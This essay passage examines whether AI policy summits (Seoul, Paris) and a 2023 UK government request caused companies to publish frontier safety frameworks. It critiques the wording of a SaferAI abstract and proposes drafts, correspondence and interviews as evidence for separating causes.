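Careless wording can suggest a cause that the dates do not support. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their frameworks before the Seoul summit opened, but the abstract of SaferAI's 2025 study begins by stating that twelve companies, including these three, published theirs "following" the summit. A reader could easily conclude, wrongly, that the summit led all twelve to publish.

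The abstract says that twelve companies "published" frameworks "following" the Seoul summit, which can mean either after it or because of it. Only nine of them published their first framework after the summit, so neither meaning is right for all twelve. The sentence is more defensible as a description of the versions that SaferAI graded, because the other three companies had all revised their frameworks since the summit. But the abstract doesn't mention revisions, so anyone who used it to measure the effect of Seoul would start with three companies too many.

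In October 2023, the UK Government wrote that companies had published their safety policies "following a request from the Technology Secretary". It is fair to read "following" as "because of" here, since the companies were replying to her letter.

SaferAI could more accurately have written that three companies published frameworks before the Seoul summit and nine did afterwards. These counts don't show how many of the nine would have published without the summit.

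### Evidence that could separate the explanations

Dated drafts would help most in identifying causes. If Amazon had a nearly complete framework in January 2024, before anyone is likely to have shown it the pledge, then the pledge did not cause Amazon to write it. The case that the pledge prompted the framework would be much stronger if the first outline dated from June 2024 and used the pledge's requirements as headings. Project plans could be just as useful. A 2023 plan to publish in March 2025 would show that the Paris summit only brought publication forward by a few weeks.

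To interpret such drafts, we would also need to know when each company first saw the text of the pledge. Letters and emails between officials and companies from the spring of 2024 could establish this. They might also show whether a company asked for changes to match a framework it was already writing, which would be direct evidence that the framework influenced the pledge. For 2023, the most useful document would be a dated copy of Michelle Donelan's letter. Anthropic's reply is dated 5 October, so dated correspondence exists at least on the company's side.

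A lack of written evidence can also be informative, but only if people would have recorded the matter in the first place. Van Evera gives the example of a supposed conspiracy by American leaders to start a war with Spain in 1898. Their diaries and letters don't mention one. Some historians take this as proof that there was no conspiracy, while others reply that conspirators avoid leaving records. A company has little reason to hide a public deadline from its own staff, so if Microsoft's internal plans never mentioned the Paris summit, that would count heavily against the deadline as the cause.

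Interviews could cover what the files leave out and might reveal causes nobody has considered. In 1969, Van Evera was studying why black political mobilisation remained low in the rural Deep South after the Voting Rights Act. Political scientists blamed apathy, while he suspected the skill of local organisers mattered more. Community leaders told him people were afraid of white coercion, and he then found substantial evidence that they were right.

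The people who drafted the frameworks could say when they started, who asked them to, and what would have happened if the Paris summit had been cancelled. Former employees may be franker than current ones. Interviews with staff at Mistral or Inflection would be especially useful, because they could say whether anyone there began a framework and why none was published.

Governments could also collect this evidence as they go. Wang and colleagues suggest that, about six months after making a commitment, companies publish a report on what they did and whether they would have acted differently without the commitment. Companies could still flatter themselves or their hosts in such a report, but they would write it while the drafts were recent and colleagues could contradict them.
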